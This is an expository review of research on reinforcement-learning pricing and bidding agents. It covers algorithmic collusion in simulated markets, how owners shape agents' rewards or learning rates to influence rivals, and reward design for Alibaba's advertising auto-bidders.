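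In another test, each agent faced a scripted seller that played grim trigger, starting at the high price and pricing low for good once undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it. These agents had never met such an opponent, so the result is mostly evidence that they had not learned anything general about sellers who retaliate. The same table could have held a working punishment rule, since the auditors wrote two by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both fitted.

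Re-pairing agents from different runs had a similar effect. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell just as far when the new partners had previously settled on the same price, so what the agents learn is specific to the partner they trained with. Calvano and colleagues also saw a drop when they re-paired their agents and let them go on learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

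The auditors relied most on a map of where prices go from each of the 225 states. In 89% of the pairs, every state led back to the same resting point, so prices would return there after a disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92%, and took it as a sign of robust cooperation. The percentage alone doesn't establish either interpretation. Two Pavlov sellers also return to the high price from every state, and Pavlov deters undercutting when the discount factor is high enough.

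The auditors agree that a single forced price cut is rarely profitable, since it lost money in 92% of their pairs. But in that test the seller goes straight back to its learned prices, which include pricing low alongside its rival. The strongest evidence against the punishment account comes from a test in which the seller can choose all of its later prices too. The auditors computed the best such plan against each partner's fixed rule, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. At least one seller could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

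That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that in about half of the sessions, each seller was already playing a best reply to the other. The auditors argue that Calvano and colleagues checked for a better single step, but that a plan that departs from the usual price and keeps departing can raise profit even when no single step does. Differences in training may also matter. The auditors stopped after a fixed two million periods and regularly restarted the market from random prices. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle the question, and someone should repeat the test with a thousand.

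The evidence so far suggests that the agents do retaliate, but that this deters only the simplest kind of undercutting. High prices seem to last mainly because the agents stop experimenting before they find the plans that would raise their profit.

If punishment kept prices high, the agents would be doing well at maximising their reward, and better learners with the same reward should also charge high prices. If the agents are instead missing a sixth of the available profit, better learners might undercut each other and bring prices down.

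### The same reward with a different way of learning

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, changed what the agent learns from each period. Their two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to make, and buyers pay at most 10. The cheaper seller gets every buyer, and the sellers split the buyers if their prices are equal. In the simplest version, the agents have no memory and put no weight on future profit, so the threat of retaliation cannot influence their prices. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reach.

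Agents that updated only the entry for the price they had charged ended at a median price of 8.34, and none of the 100 runs ended below 5.06. A second group also calculated what every other price would have earned in the same period and updated those entries too. These agents reached 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods.

The high prices come from out-of-date entries. Each entry starts between 10 and 20, more than any price can earn, so at first the agent lowers the entry for each price it tries and moves on to another. When an agent charges more than its rival, it sells nothing, and its entry for that price falls. Eventually both sellers happen to charge the same high price, which in one run was 8.89 and earned each of them about 3.4. If no other entry in either table is higher than that profit, neither seller changes its price again. A price one step lower would earn almost twice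 as much, but its entry was last updated when the rival charged less, and the agent never tries it again. Updating every entry removes the problem, just as it restored competition in the first-price auctions that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated.

A seller can work out what other prices would have earned only if it knows demand and its rival's price, which a real seller may not. Asker and colleagues therefore tried telling the agents only that a seller never sells more by charging more. An agent that sells one unit at 8 then knows that it would have sold at least one at 7. With this information, all 100 runs ended between 2.03 and 3.84. Random experiments helped less. Even with the most experimentation they tried, the median was 4.15 and some runs still ended at 10.

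They then gave the agents a memory of the last pair of prices and a discount factor of 0.95.

| What the agent learns from | Final price, no weight on the future | Median final price, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 (median) | 10.00 |
| The same, plus the fact that demand falls as price rises | 2.03 to 3.84 (range) | 7.50 |
| Every price it could have charged | 2.13 (all runs) | 6.25 |

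The right-hand column uses a coarser list of prices, on which the competitive price can be as high as 2.51. Giving weight to future profits raises prices in every row, including the row with the best-informed agents. Those agents know exactly what a different price would have earned today, but not how it would have affected later profits, because they never charge it. Their estimate of those later profits can stay wrong indefinitely.

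Adding a third seller lowered the median price from 6.25 to 3.34 for the well-informed agents, but just from 10 to 9.17 for agents that learned only from their own price.

Calvano and colleagues found near-competitive prices when their agents ignored future profits, while Asker and colleagues found high prices among agents that learn only from the price they charge. The most likely reason for the difference is how the agents explored. Those in the first experiment tried every price at random many times, while those in the second tried each price only because their initial value estimates were high, and then stopped exploring. High initial estimates also produced the low bids that Bichler and colleagues managed to remove from display-advertising auctions.

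Poorer learning can also lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when agents had 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, with the same amount of training. With more prices, each entry in an agent's table is updated much less often, and the agents find it harder to settle on a high price together.

Newer learning methods need less training because a neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests soft actor-critic in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. One network chooses prices, and a second estimates how much they will earn in the long run. Training took about 50,000 periods instead of about a million. The profit gain ranged from 10% to 60% across runs and averaged about 30%, which is lower than two sellers would get by picking prices at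 random from the allowed range. In 36% of the tests, a one-period price cut did not raise the seller's profit, and in most of the others the gain was only hundredths of a percent.

During training in this experiment, each agent's reward is its own profit plus a bonus for unpredictable prices. Soft actor-critic adds this bonus to keep the agent exploring and adjusts its size over time. The final tests leave out the bonus and use each agent's average price in each situation.

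A footnote in the same paper may matter more in practice than the main result. Agents using proximal policy optimisation, another modern method, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months if prices are set hourly. They charged high prices whatever the rival did. Such an agent would be risky for its owner because any rival could undercut it without retaliation. But if both sellers used one, their customers would pay close to the monopoly price, and a competition authority would find no retaliation between the sellers.

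### When own-profit agents charge less

The sellers so far have controlled only their price. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy with 1,000 workers, a bank and 100 consumer-goods firms. Between one and twenty of these firms were Q-learners, and each chose how far to change both its price and its output. The other firms followed a fixed rule that moved their price towards the market average and their output towards last period's demand. Each consumer visited between two and ten firms at random and bought from the cheapest first. Firms couldn't store unsold goods.

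The reward was the firm's profit after inflation, except that a firm whose assets were used up received −100 instead:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if assets are positive} \\ -100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a simple way to include solvency in a reward, but it gives the agent a reason to keep a safety margin only to the extent that the agent learns which situations tend to end in bankruptcy.

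The agents learned three strategies, including dumping, in which a firm floods the market with cheap goods. The most profitable strategy depended on how many firms each consumer visited and how many other firms were learning. When each agent had its own table, the agents split into groups that used different strategies, which increased their market power and profits. Total output in the economy always rose with the number of learning firms, although some strategies also made it less stable.

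The outcome probably differs from that in two-seller markets partly because at least 80 of the 100 firms followed a fixed rule. An agent that cuts its price in such a market takes customers from firms that adjust slowly and mechanically, and it has few partners for settling on a high price. The market, rather than the designer, therefore determines whether rewarding agents with their own profit encourages aggressive selling or restraint.

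Advertising can also lead agents rewarded with their own profit to charge lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) model two sellers on a site like Amazon. Each seller's Q-learning agent chooses a price and a bid for the sponsored place at the top of the search results. The seller's profit is its revenue minus production costs, advertising costs and the platform's commission.

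Some buyers look only at the first result because searching further takes time and effort. The more such buyers there are, the more the sponsored place is worth. Fully informed competitors would bid heavily for it and pass the cost on in their prices. The learning agents instead settled on low bids. When searching took a lot of time and effort, the saving on advertising outweighed the agents' tendency to raise prices, and buyers paid less than they would have under full competition.

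The refineries that bid low for pollution permits kept the whole saving because the emissions cap fixed how much they could produce. Sellers on such sites face no cap. They pay for advertising by the click, so cheaper clicks lower the cost of winning another sale, and a lower price attracts buyers who would otherwise have shopped elsewhere. Prices are compared with those in a market where sellers spend much of their income competing for advertising, so a price below that benchmark is not necessarily low by other standards.

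Zhao and Berman also looked for the effect in real data from more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon, covering about two million products. They estimated search costs from how sales changed with a product's position on the page, and the use of pricing software from how sellers' prices moved together. Prices were lower where both estimates were high. This fits the model, but it is a correlation that relies on two estimates, and the data don't show what reward any of the software used.

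The platform can influence these outcomes without changing any agent's reward function. In Zhao and Berman's simulations, a higher minimum bid for the sponsored place led the agents to bid even lower and didn't increase the platform's profit. A higher commission did increase it, and buyers and sellers were still better off. A platform can also show buyers the cheaper seller first. As Asker and colleagues report, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found that such rules can limit collusion even among Q-learning sellers and can benefit the platform. Each agent is still rewarded with its own profit, but a price cut now earns more because it also brings in more buyers.

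### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied margins at German petrol stations as pricing software spread. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports their main finding that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software and did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. Asker and colleagues give the increase as up to 38%.

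As in the simulations, it takes at least two algorithms to raise prices, and margins rose gradually, as they would if the software were learning. The timing fits less well. The stations changed prices about once an hour and margins took a couple of years to rise, so there were fewer than 20,000 price changes. At that pace, the million periods that Q-learning needs would take more than a century, and even the 50,000 that soft actor-critic needs would take almost six years. The software may have learned from past data or in simulation before it went live, or it may not have learned by trial and error at all. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that human managers also took about two years to learn to coordinate petrol prices.

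The study can't show what the software was rewarded for, because Assad and her co-authors had to infer which stations used it, and firms rarely disclose how their pricing programs work. The programs may have maximised profit, revenue or a target margin. Some may have followed fixed rules, such as matching the price at the station across the road within minutes, which can raise margins without a reward function.

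Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market. An authority could then also read the reward function. If the reward were the station's own profit, the authority would learn very little from it, because in the simplest market that Asker and colleagues built, that reward led to a price of either 2.13 or 8.34, depending only on which entries the agent updated.

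## Owners who give their agent a goal other than profit

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by giving its agent a different goal, because rivals react to what the agent does. Economists worked this out in the 1980s for owners who hire managers, with an early version by John Vickers in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) analysed owners who choose their managers' incentives before the managers compete.

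In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner first picks a weight α, and the managers then compete to maximise a mixture of profit and revenue. If a learning agent takes the manager's place, its reward is

$$r_i = \alpha_i \pi_i + (1-\alpha_i) S_i$$

where π is profit and S is revenue. With α = 1 this is the own-profit reward, and with α = 0 the agent maximises revenue and ignores costs.

Suppose firms A and B make the same product for 40 a unit, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output. A's reward is then

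$$r_A = (100 - q_A - q_B - 40\alpha_A)\,q_A$$

so α only changes the unit cost that the agent takes into account. With α = 0.625, A's agent behaves like a profit-maximiser whose units cost 25 instead of 40. Its best output, given B's, is

$$q_A = \frac{100 - 40\alpha_A - q_B}{2}$$

When both agents maximise profit, each makes 20 units and earns 400. If only A's owner switches to α = 0.625, A's agent produces more, which lowers the price, and B's agent does best by cutting back. A settles at 30 units and B at 15. A's margin falls from 20 to 15 per unit, but A sells 50% more units, so its profit rises to 450.

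| α for A and B | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| 0.625 and 1 | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |
| 0 and 1 | 46.7 and 6.7 | 46.7 | 311 and 44 |
| 0 and 0 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 33.3 | −222 and −222 |

B's owner can do the same. For these numbers, Fershtman and Judd's formula puts A's best weight at 0.875 − α_B/4 and B's at 0.875 − α_A/4. Both conditions hold when each weight is 0.7, and each firm then earns 288. Both owners would earn more if both returned to α = 1, but an owner who returns alone while the rival stays at 0.7 earns 256 instead of 288.

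The last two rows show the risk of rewarding an agent for revenue because revenue is easier to measure. Giving revenue a little weight helps A, but rewarding revenue alone leaves it with 311, less than it started with. If both owners reward revenue alone, the agents sell below cost.

A relative reward also makes an agent more aggressive, as it did in the permit auctions that Ng and colleagues simulated. With this reward, A's agent makes 30 units whatever B does. Against a profit-maximising rival, A earns 450, the same as with the best α. If both owners used a relative reward, their agents would make 60 units in total, drive the price down to 40 and earn nothing.

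Fershtman and Judd leave the rival's profit out of the manager's pay. One reason is that a firm knows its own figures better than its competitor's. Another is that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, since it would make collusion easier.

According to Fershtman and Judd, A's owner gives the agent an incentive instead of ordering it to make 30 units because the owner doesn't yet know demand and wants a manager who will adapt to it. Owners would use a learning agent for the same reason. But the owner still needs a rough idea of demand to choose α. If the price were 120 minus total output, for example, A's best α against a profit-maximising rival would be 0.5.

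### When firms set prices

If the firms sell different brands and compete on price, each owner should make its agent less aggressive than a profit-maximiser.

Two sellers, A and B, each have a unit cost of 40. Each sells 20 units when their prices are equal, and one more or one fewer for every unit of money its price is below or above its rival's. If both agents maximise profit, both charge 60 and earn 400, as before. Suppose A's owner sets α = 1.375. The weight on revenue is then negative, so A's agent is penalised for revenue and behaves as if each unit cost 55. It raises its price to 70, and B's agent then does best by charging 65. A sells only 15 units but makes 30 on each, for a profit of 450, while B makes 625.

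If both owners choose their weights this way, both settle on α = 1.5. Each agent then charges 80 and each firm earns 800. The example exaggerates the gain because buyers always purchase 40 units in total, however high the prices.

In both examples A's owner wants B to compete less hard. When firms choose quantities, B's best response to more output from A is to produce less, so A should produce more. When they choose prices, B's best response to a higher price from A is to raise its own, so A should charge more. Sklivas likewise found that letting owners choose the incentives brings quantity-setting firms closer to perfect competition, which helps buyers, and price-setting firms closer to collusion, which harms them.

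Fanti and Scrimitore (2017) describe an exception in *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing*. If one firm also sells its rival an essential input, as a telephone company may do with its network, both firms gain from delegation when they choose quantities and lose when they choose prices. The supplier profits from its rival's sales, so when the firms choose quantities, it penalises its own agent for selling and earns more from the input. To know which way to change the reward, an owner therefore needs to know who supplies whom as well as how the firms compete.

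### Whether the rival has to see the reward

Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract. They argue that firms rarely change these contracts, so managers would learn one another's incentives over time. They also argue that every owner wants its own manager's incentives to be public.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose A's owner sets α = 0.625 in the quantity example and B doesn't notice. B keeps making 20 units, A's agent makes 27.5, and the price drops to 52.5. A earns 344 instead of 400. In the price example, if B keeps its price at 60, A's agent charges 67.5 and A again earns 344 instead of 400.

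Announcing the reward may not help, because B may not believe it. If B does believe it and cuts its output to 15, A's owner can secretly switch the agent back to profit. The agent then makes 22.5 units and A earns 506. If B's owner works this out, they have good reason to ignore the announcement, in which case A's owner does best by rewarding profit. A firm can change a reward function overnight and outsiders rarely see it, whereas a manager's contract may be hard to rewrite secretly.

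Evidence from human managers gives the model little support. In 2000, *Executive compensation in oligopolies* tested the model's predictions on pay data and failed to confirm them. The study found that the effects of profit and sales on pay varied significantly between firms and industries. Executive pay also serves other purposes, so a weak result doesn't refute the theory, but there is little basis for assuming that owners already choose incentives this way.

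Learning agents change the problem because they can respond to a rival's output without knowing the rival's reward. When A's agent starts making 27.5 units, B's agent learns that it now earns more by making 16.25. A's profit is then 447, and as both agents keep adjusting, their outputs approach 30 and 15 units. If A secretly switches its agent's goal back to profit, A benefits only briefly, because B's agent soon learns that a larger output is more profitable again.

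A's owner loses about 56 in each period that B stays at 20 units and gains about 50 in each period after B has adjusted. If B's agent takes 100 periods to adapt, A needs more than 100 further periods to break even. The strategy would be hard to justify against a Q-learner that takes hundreds of thousands of periods to adapt.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, prove that this indirect route can work. They consider people who enter a cost or a value into bidding or trading software, which then plays many rounds for them. The software minimises regret, meaning that over a long run it earns nearly as much as it would have by always using the single action that turned out best. It optimises for whatever number its user entered, so entering a false number amounts to giving it a different reward function.

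In their main example, the price is 1 minus total output and each firm's unit cost is 1/2. If both users enter their true cost, each earns 1/36. If only one user enters a false cost of 3/8, that user earns 1/32, which is 12.5% more. If each user enters the false cost that is best against the other's, both enter 2/5 and each earns 1/50, which is 28% less than with the true cost. These percentages match the changes from 400 to 450 and from 400 to 288, because understating the cost is equivalent to lowering α.

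The two firms avoid this outcome only if one would produce nothing when both state their true costs, or if both have zero costs. In some other cases, a firm with lower costs can understate them so far that its rival stops producing. The lower-cost firm then earns more profit, even though the market price is lower than if both had been truthful.

Kolumbus and Nisan give one game in which misreporting improves the outcome for both users. They also give a family of games, similar to matching pennies, in which both users misreport and get exactly what they would have got by reporting truthfully. Misreporting helps an owner only if the change in their agent's behaviour leads the other agent to do something more useful to that owner. In the earlier game with a high and a low price, A's owner can't gain by misreporting if both agents look only at the current period, because B's agent prices low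 whatever A does.

The proofs apply to average results over a very long run, in games where regret-minimising agents are known to settle at an equilibrium. Q-learners that remember past prices may not settle at that equilibrium. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, sellers rewarded for plain profit already charged well above the one-period equilibrium price, so the best false cost for such an agent could be quite different.

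In a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan find that users gain by misreporting their values to their agents in second-price auctions, even though honest bidding is normally the best strategy there. In first-price auctions, where people normally bid less than an item is worth to them, users do best by reporting their true values.

The second-price result arises because an agent that always loses learns nothing about its bids. According to *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), such an agent bids at random between zero and its value. Suppose an item is worth 1 to user A and 0.8 to user B. If both report their true values to their agents, A's agent wins every time and pays about 0.4 on average, and B gets nothing. If B reports a value of 1.2 instead, B's agent may become the regular winner, leaving A's agent to bid at random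 between 0 and 1. B then pays about 0.5 on average for an item worth 0.8 to B.

The 2024 paper's remedy is to run a different kind of truthful auction in some randomly chosen rounds, so that agents learn to bid the value their users entered. Users then have no reason to enter a false value. The seller loses a little revenue in those rounds but gets more competitive bids in the others.

Owners can also change each other's rewards by offering payments. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) analyses a second-price auction in which the owner who values the item most promises the others a small payment. With the right terms, the others' agents learn to bid zero, and the first owner's agent wins at a price of zero. In the example where the owners value the item at 1 and 0.8, a tiny side payment would save the winner from paying a price of 0.4 or more. A competition authority would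 probably call this bid rigging, even though each agent only learns which bids earn the most.

### Choosing how fast the agent learns

A firm can also influence its rival by changing how quickly its own agent learns, while leaving the agent's reward unchanged. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, October 2026) analyses this with two firms that each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 8 if both price high and loses 1 if both price low. If only one prices high, it loses 3 and the other earns 9. The low price is therefore better whatever the rival does, and both agents end up charging it.

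Each agent starts with a 90% chance of pricing high and lowers that chance over time. The chance falls faster when the agent's owner sets a higher learning rate and when switching to the low price is more profitable. Switching earns a firm 1 more if its rival prices high and 2 more if its rival prices low. So if A's agent learns fast and cuts its price sooner, B's agent has a stronger reason to cut too, which shortens the period in which B still charges high prices.

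If firm B's learning rate is 1, firm A does best with about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates, they settle on about 0.48. By the same equations, compared with both firms using a rate of 1, prices then take roughly twice as long to reach the competitive level, and each firm's discounted average profit rises from 2.5 to 4.3. More patient owners choose even slower agents. Halving the rate at which owners discount future profit also halves the best learning rate.

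The incentive disappears if charging the low price gains a firm at least as much against a high-price rival as against a low-price one. Each firm then always prefers to learn faster. The earlier price game, with profits of 8, 10, 2 and 4, meets this condition because the low price gains 2 in either case.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that regulators should look at more than final prices. An authority that ran these agents until they settled would see competitive prices and miss the profits the firms made while prices were falling. The model is very simple, with two prices and agents that always know which direction raises profit, so its numbers are a poor guide to any real market. Even so, it suggests that an authority could ask a firm which learning rate it chose and why.

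Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found another advantage of learning slowly. They trained two Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, but let one stop experimenting sooner. The agent that experimented longer earned more, because it could still adapt after its rival's behaviour had become fixed. Most earlier experiments gave both agents identical settings, which hides this effect. Competing firms are unlikely to pick identical settings unless they coordinate or buy the same software.

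### Adding a second objective

Grondin and colleagues also built an agent that can pursue two objectives at once. The agent enters a market as a newcomer and faces an incumbent whose pricing rule no longer changes. In one version, the newcomer tries to exploit the incumbent. In the other, its reward also includes the incumbent's market share, multiplied by a chosen weight.

To give its rival a larger share, the newcomer has to charge more than it otherwise would, as price-setting firms should under the delegation model. The newcomer's owner loses some customers, but both owners make good money, so the incumbent's owner has little reason to replace its software. Market share is an imperfect measure of the rival's profit, though, because the rival can also gain customers by charging low prices. An owner who used this reward would also face Fershtman and Judd's legal concern about paying an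 agent to help a competitor.

The newcomer is a deep Q-network that takes the last ten periods as input. It starts with a store of 4,000 past observations and keeps a second store of the 400 most recent ones, drawing more on recent data when its profit falls. Both versions settled quickly. Grondin and colleagues then paired the incumbent with a newcomer that was trying to exploit it, and made the incumbent suddenly drop its price to just above the competitive level. The newcomer cut its own price at once and adjusted again when the incumbent changed back. Ordinary Q-learners had responded to such a change with a cut too small to keep their customers.

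A second objective can also help a whole group. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that act for people in a simulated energy market receive a bonus when they lower prices for others by giving up their own best choice. The agents learned to take turns, and their total cost fell. In a version with four appliances, the bonus helped them find the best stable outcome for the group more often. But if only one owner uses the bonus, that owner may bear the cost of everyone else's savings, like the seller in the price game who earned 2 because only its own agent put weight on the rival's profit.

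Price stability is another possible objective, for example because customers dislike frequent changes. Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, trained four sellers with a reward of the form

$$r_t = (R_t - R_{t-1}) - k\,(\Delta p_t)^2$$

where R is revenue, Δp is the change in price and k sets the size of the penalty. Each seller had five products and set prices every week for two simulated years. A demand model based on sales by a British gift retailer between 2009 and 2011 determined how much customers bought. Hazenberg and colleagues compared three learning methods with sellers that followed fixed rules, such as matching competitors or adding a standard markup.

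| Four sellers of the same type | Average revenue per seller | Average weekly price change | Weeks with a change above 1% | Jain's fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | £22,817 | 1.1% | 31% | 0.99 |
| MADDPG (training uses all sellers' data) | £89,861 | 1.5% | 42% | 0.88 |
| QMIX (one shared reward) | £393,121 | 2.4% | 55% | 0.70 |
| Independent deep Q-networks | £997,669 | 3.6% | 76% | 0.58 |

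All three kinds of learner changed their prices more than the fixed-rule sellers, which had no penalty to avoid. Hazenberg and colleagues didn't train any agents without the penalty, so their results can't show how much it stabilised prices.

The squared term also has a loophole, because it discourages sudden jumps far more than a steady climb. Ten increases of 2% raise a price slightly more than one increase of 20%, but their total penalty is a tenth as large. If every change were an increase, an average change of 3.6% a week would multiply a price almost fortyfold in two years.

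A 10% price increase reduced sales to the simulated customers by only about 0.7%, and Hazenberg and colleagues report that several agents exploited this by raising prices again and again. The enormous revenues are probably due more to the demand model than to the agents' skill, since real customers would stop buying long before a mug cost forty times as much.

Hazenberg and colleagues measured fairness but didn't reward it. Their measure, Jain's index, compares the sellers' revenues. With four sellers, it equals 1 if they all earn the same and 0.25 if one earns everything. It doesn't measure fairness to customers, so four sellers that all charge the same exorbitant price can get a perfect score.

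The learning method can also affect this index when agents are rewarded only for profit. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, three sellers trained on profit alone in a simulation built from similar retail data. The index was 0.96 with MADDPG and 0.78 with independent learners, which earned about a fifth less than the MADDPG agents. Among the agents that Hazenberg and colleagues trained, independent learners also had the lowest index, but they earned the most.

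## Advertisers' bidding agents on Alibaba

Alibaba, not the merchants, writes the reward functions of the agents that bid on merchants' behalf on Taobao, its shopping site. It auctions advertising slots one at a time as shoppers open pages, and offers merchants software that does the bidding. A merchant enters a budget and a goal, such as clicks or purchases, and an agent works out how much to bid for each slot. Alibaba therefore sets the rewards of agents that compete with each other and receives the money they spend.

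Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, describe the task as follows. Slots come up one after another during the day. For each slot t, agent i observes the slot's value to its advertiser (typically the predicted chance that the shopper will click or buy), the remaining budget and the time left. Each slot is sold in a second-price auction. Over the day, the agent has to

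$$\max \sum_t v_i^t x_i^t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t p^t x_i^t \le B_i$$

where v is the slot's value, x is 1 if the agent wins it and 0 otherwise, p is the price and B is the budget. The agent's individual reward is v for every slot it wins and zero for every other slot.

This reward differs from an own-profit reward because it doesn't subtract the price. An agent that wins a slot worth 0.5 receives 0.5 whether the advertiser pays 0.1 or 2. Paying a high price leaves less money for later slots, but money left at the end of the day earns the agent nothing. An agent with more money than it can use therefore has no reason to bid low. The reward suits an advertiser who has decided to spend the whole budget, but not one who would like to keep some of it.

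### Two systems from 2018

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) gave each of 1,000 ads in Taobao's search results its own deep Q-network. Once an hour the agent chose a multiplier, and for the next hour the software bid that multiplier times the predicted chance of a purchase. The reward was the value of the purchases the ad brought in during that hour.

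The researchers chose hourly decisions because agents that decided auction by auction learned patterns specific to a single day. In simulations with ten ads, the auction-by-auction agents raised purchases per yuan of advertising by 250% on the day they trained on but lowered them by 10% on the next. The hourly agents raised them by 120% on the training day and 99% on the next.

In live auctions, the hourly agents got 35% more purchases per yuan than Alibaba's usual keyword bids for ten ads that shared no keywords. When all 1,000 ads used the agents, the gain was only 6%. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the ads were now competing with each other, so they added a second part to each agent's reward, the total purchases from all the ads. They don't say how they weighted the two parts. If the weights were equal, an ad's own purchases counted twice in its reward and the other ads' purchases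 counted once, which corresponds to λ = 1/2 in the general formula.

This is how the two rewards compared in a one-day live test on 5 February 2018, with changes measured against the keyword bids:

| Reward | Purchases per yuan | Clicks that led to a purchase | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own purchases | +6.3% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| Own purchases plus everyone's | +13.0% | +12.6% | −0.7% |

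Nearly all of the extra gain from the shared reward came from clicks that were more likely to lead to a purchase, probably because the agents had become better at leaving each shopper to the ad that suited them. Rawat describes this as a case of independent agents bidding up each other's costs until a shared reward restores the gains, but that doesn't fit the prices very well, since clicks were cheapest with the own-purchases reward.

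In *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2018) studied bidding for ads in the Taobao app's home-page feed. They sorted nearly 295,000 merchants into three groups by sales and gave each group one agent, which could raise or lower the merchants' own bids by up to 90%. The reward was the sales that the ads produced. During training, each agent's value estimates took account of the other agents' bids, so the agents were not fully independent learners. The tests replayed three hours of logged auctions in a simulator.

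| Who sets the bids | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total sales (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants, by hand | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Agents rewarded for their own group's sales | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |
| Agents rewarded for total sales | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |

The joint reward raised total sales by 7%, but this could be chance, because the totals varied between runs with standard deviations of 757 and 1,144 yuan. Chance does not explain the 85% fall in group 2's sales, which left them lower than its merchants had achieved by hand. Meanwhile, the group that already sold the most gained nearly 6,000 yuan.

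Jin and colleagues also switched the groups one at a time from manual bids to learning agents with the joint reward. Group 1's sales jumped to 4,040 yuan when it alone had an agent, then fell to 3,370 when group 2 joined and to 1,185 when group 3 joined. Group 2's sales reached 7,088 yuan when it joined, then fell to 698 when group 3 did. Early results would therefore have misled a merchant about what the service would deliver once everyone used it.

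In *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021) object that nothing in either system stops the agents from colluding on extremely low bids. The published tests show no sign of such collusion. In the search auctions the price per click hardly changed, and in the display simulations the agents spent more than 99% of their budgets under both rewards. But Wen and colleagues showed with just two bidders that a joint reward can reward low bidding.

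### Two bidders with individual or joint rewards

Wen and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-networks for 50,000 episodes. Both drew their values for each slot from the same distribution. The experimenters varied the total budget and how much of it each agent received. With the largest budget, three ways of splitting it gave these results:

| Reward | Total value won | Platform's revenue |
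|---|---|---|
| Individual | 56 to 58 | 69 to 85 |
| Joint | 64 | 26 to 30 |

The joint reward raised total value by about 12% and cut the platform's revenue by more than 60%.

Suppose a slot is worth 0.9 to advertiser A and 0.5 to advertiser B. With individual rewards, B's agent gets 0.5 for winning and nothing for losing, so it outbids A whenever it has money to spare. With the joint reward, both agents get 0.9 if A wins and 0.5 if B wins, so B's agent does better by losing. Its reward for this slot is the same whether it bids zero or just below A's bid. But A pays whatever B bid, so a lower bid from B leaves A with more money for slots later in the day. Over many episodes, this small advantage leads both agents to bid low on slots that are worth more to the other advertiser.

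The advertising agents bid low even though their reward contains no prices. The refineries with a joint reward similarly stopped paying for permits, but their reward included the payments.

The joint reward also weakened the advantage of a large budget. An agent with 70% of the money won a value of 36 to 41 with individual rewards, depending on the total budget, and 33 to 38 with the joint reward. An agent with 30% of the money won 16 to 22 with individual rewards and 20 to 30 with the joint reward. Small advertisers benefited here because their slots were worth as much as anyone else's. In the display simulation, where the reward was sales in yuan, the joint reward favoured merchants whose ads sold more.

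### Sharing the reward by bid

Wen and colleagues wanted the higher total value of the joint reward without the low prices. Their system, MAAB, divides the joint reward among the agents according to their bids:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\tau}} \; r^{\text{tot}}$$

Here b is an agent's bid and r^tot is the total value that all the agents won. The fraction is a softmax, a standard way of turning numbers into shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the shares depend on the bids. When τ is close to zero, the highest bidder gets almost everything, as with individual rewards. When τ is very large, every agent gets an equal share, which amounts to the joint reward.

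In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues set τ to 4 and let agents bid from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Suppose A bids 3 for the slot that is worth 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B. B's agent would receive the following rewards:

| B's bid | Winner | Individual reward | Joint reward | Shared by bid, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 2.75 | A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

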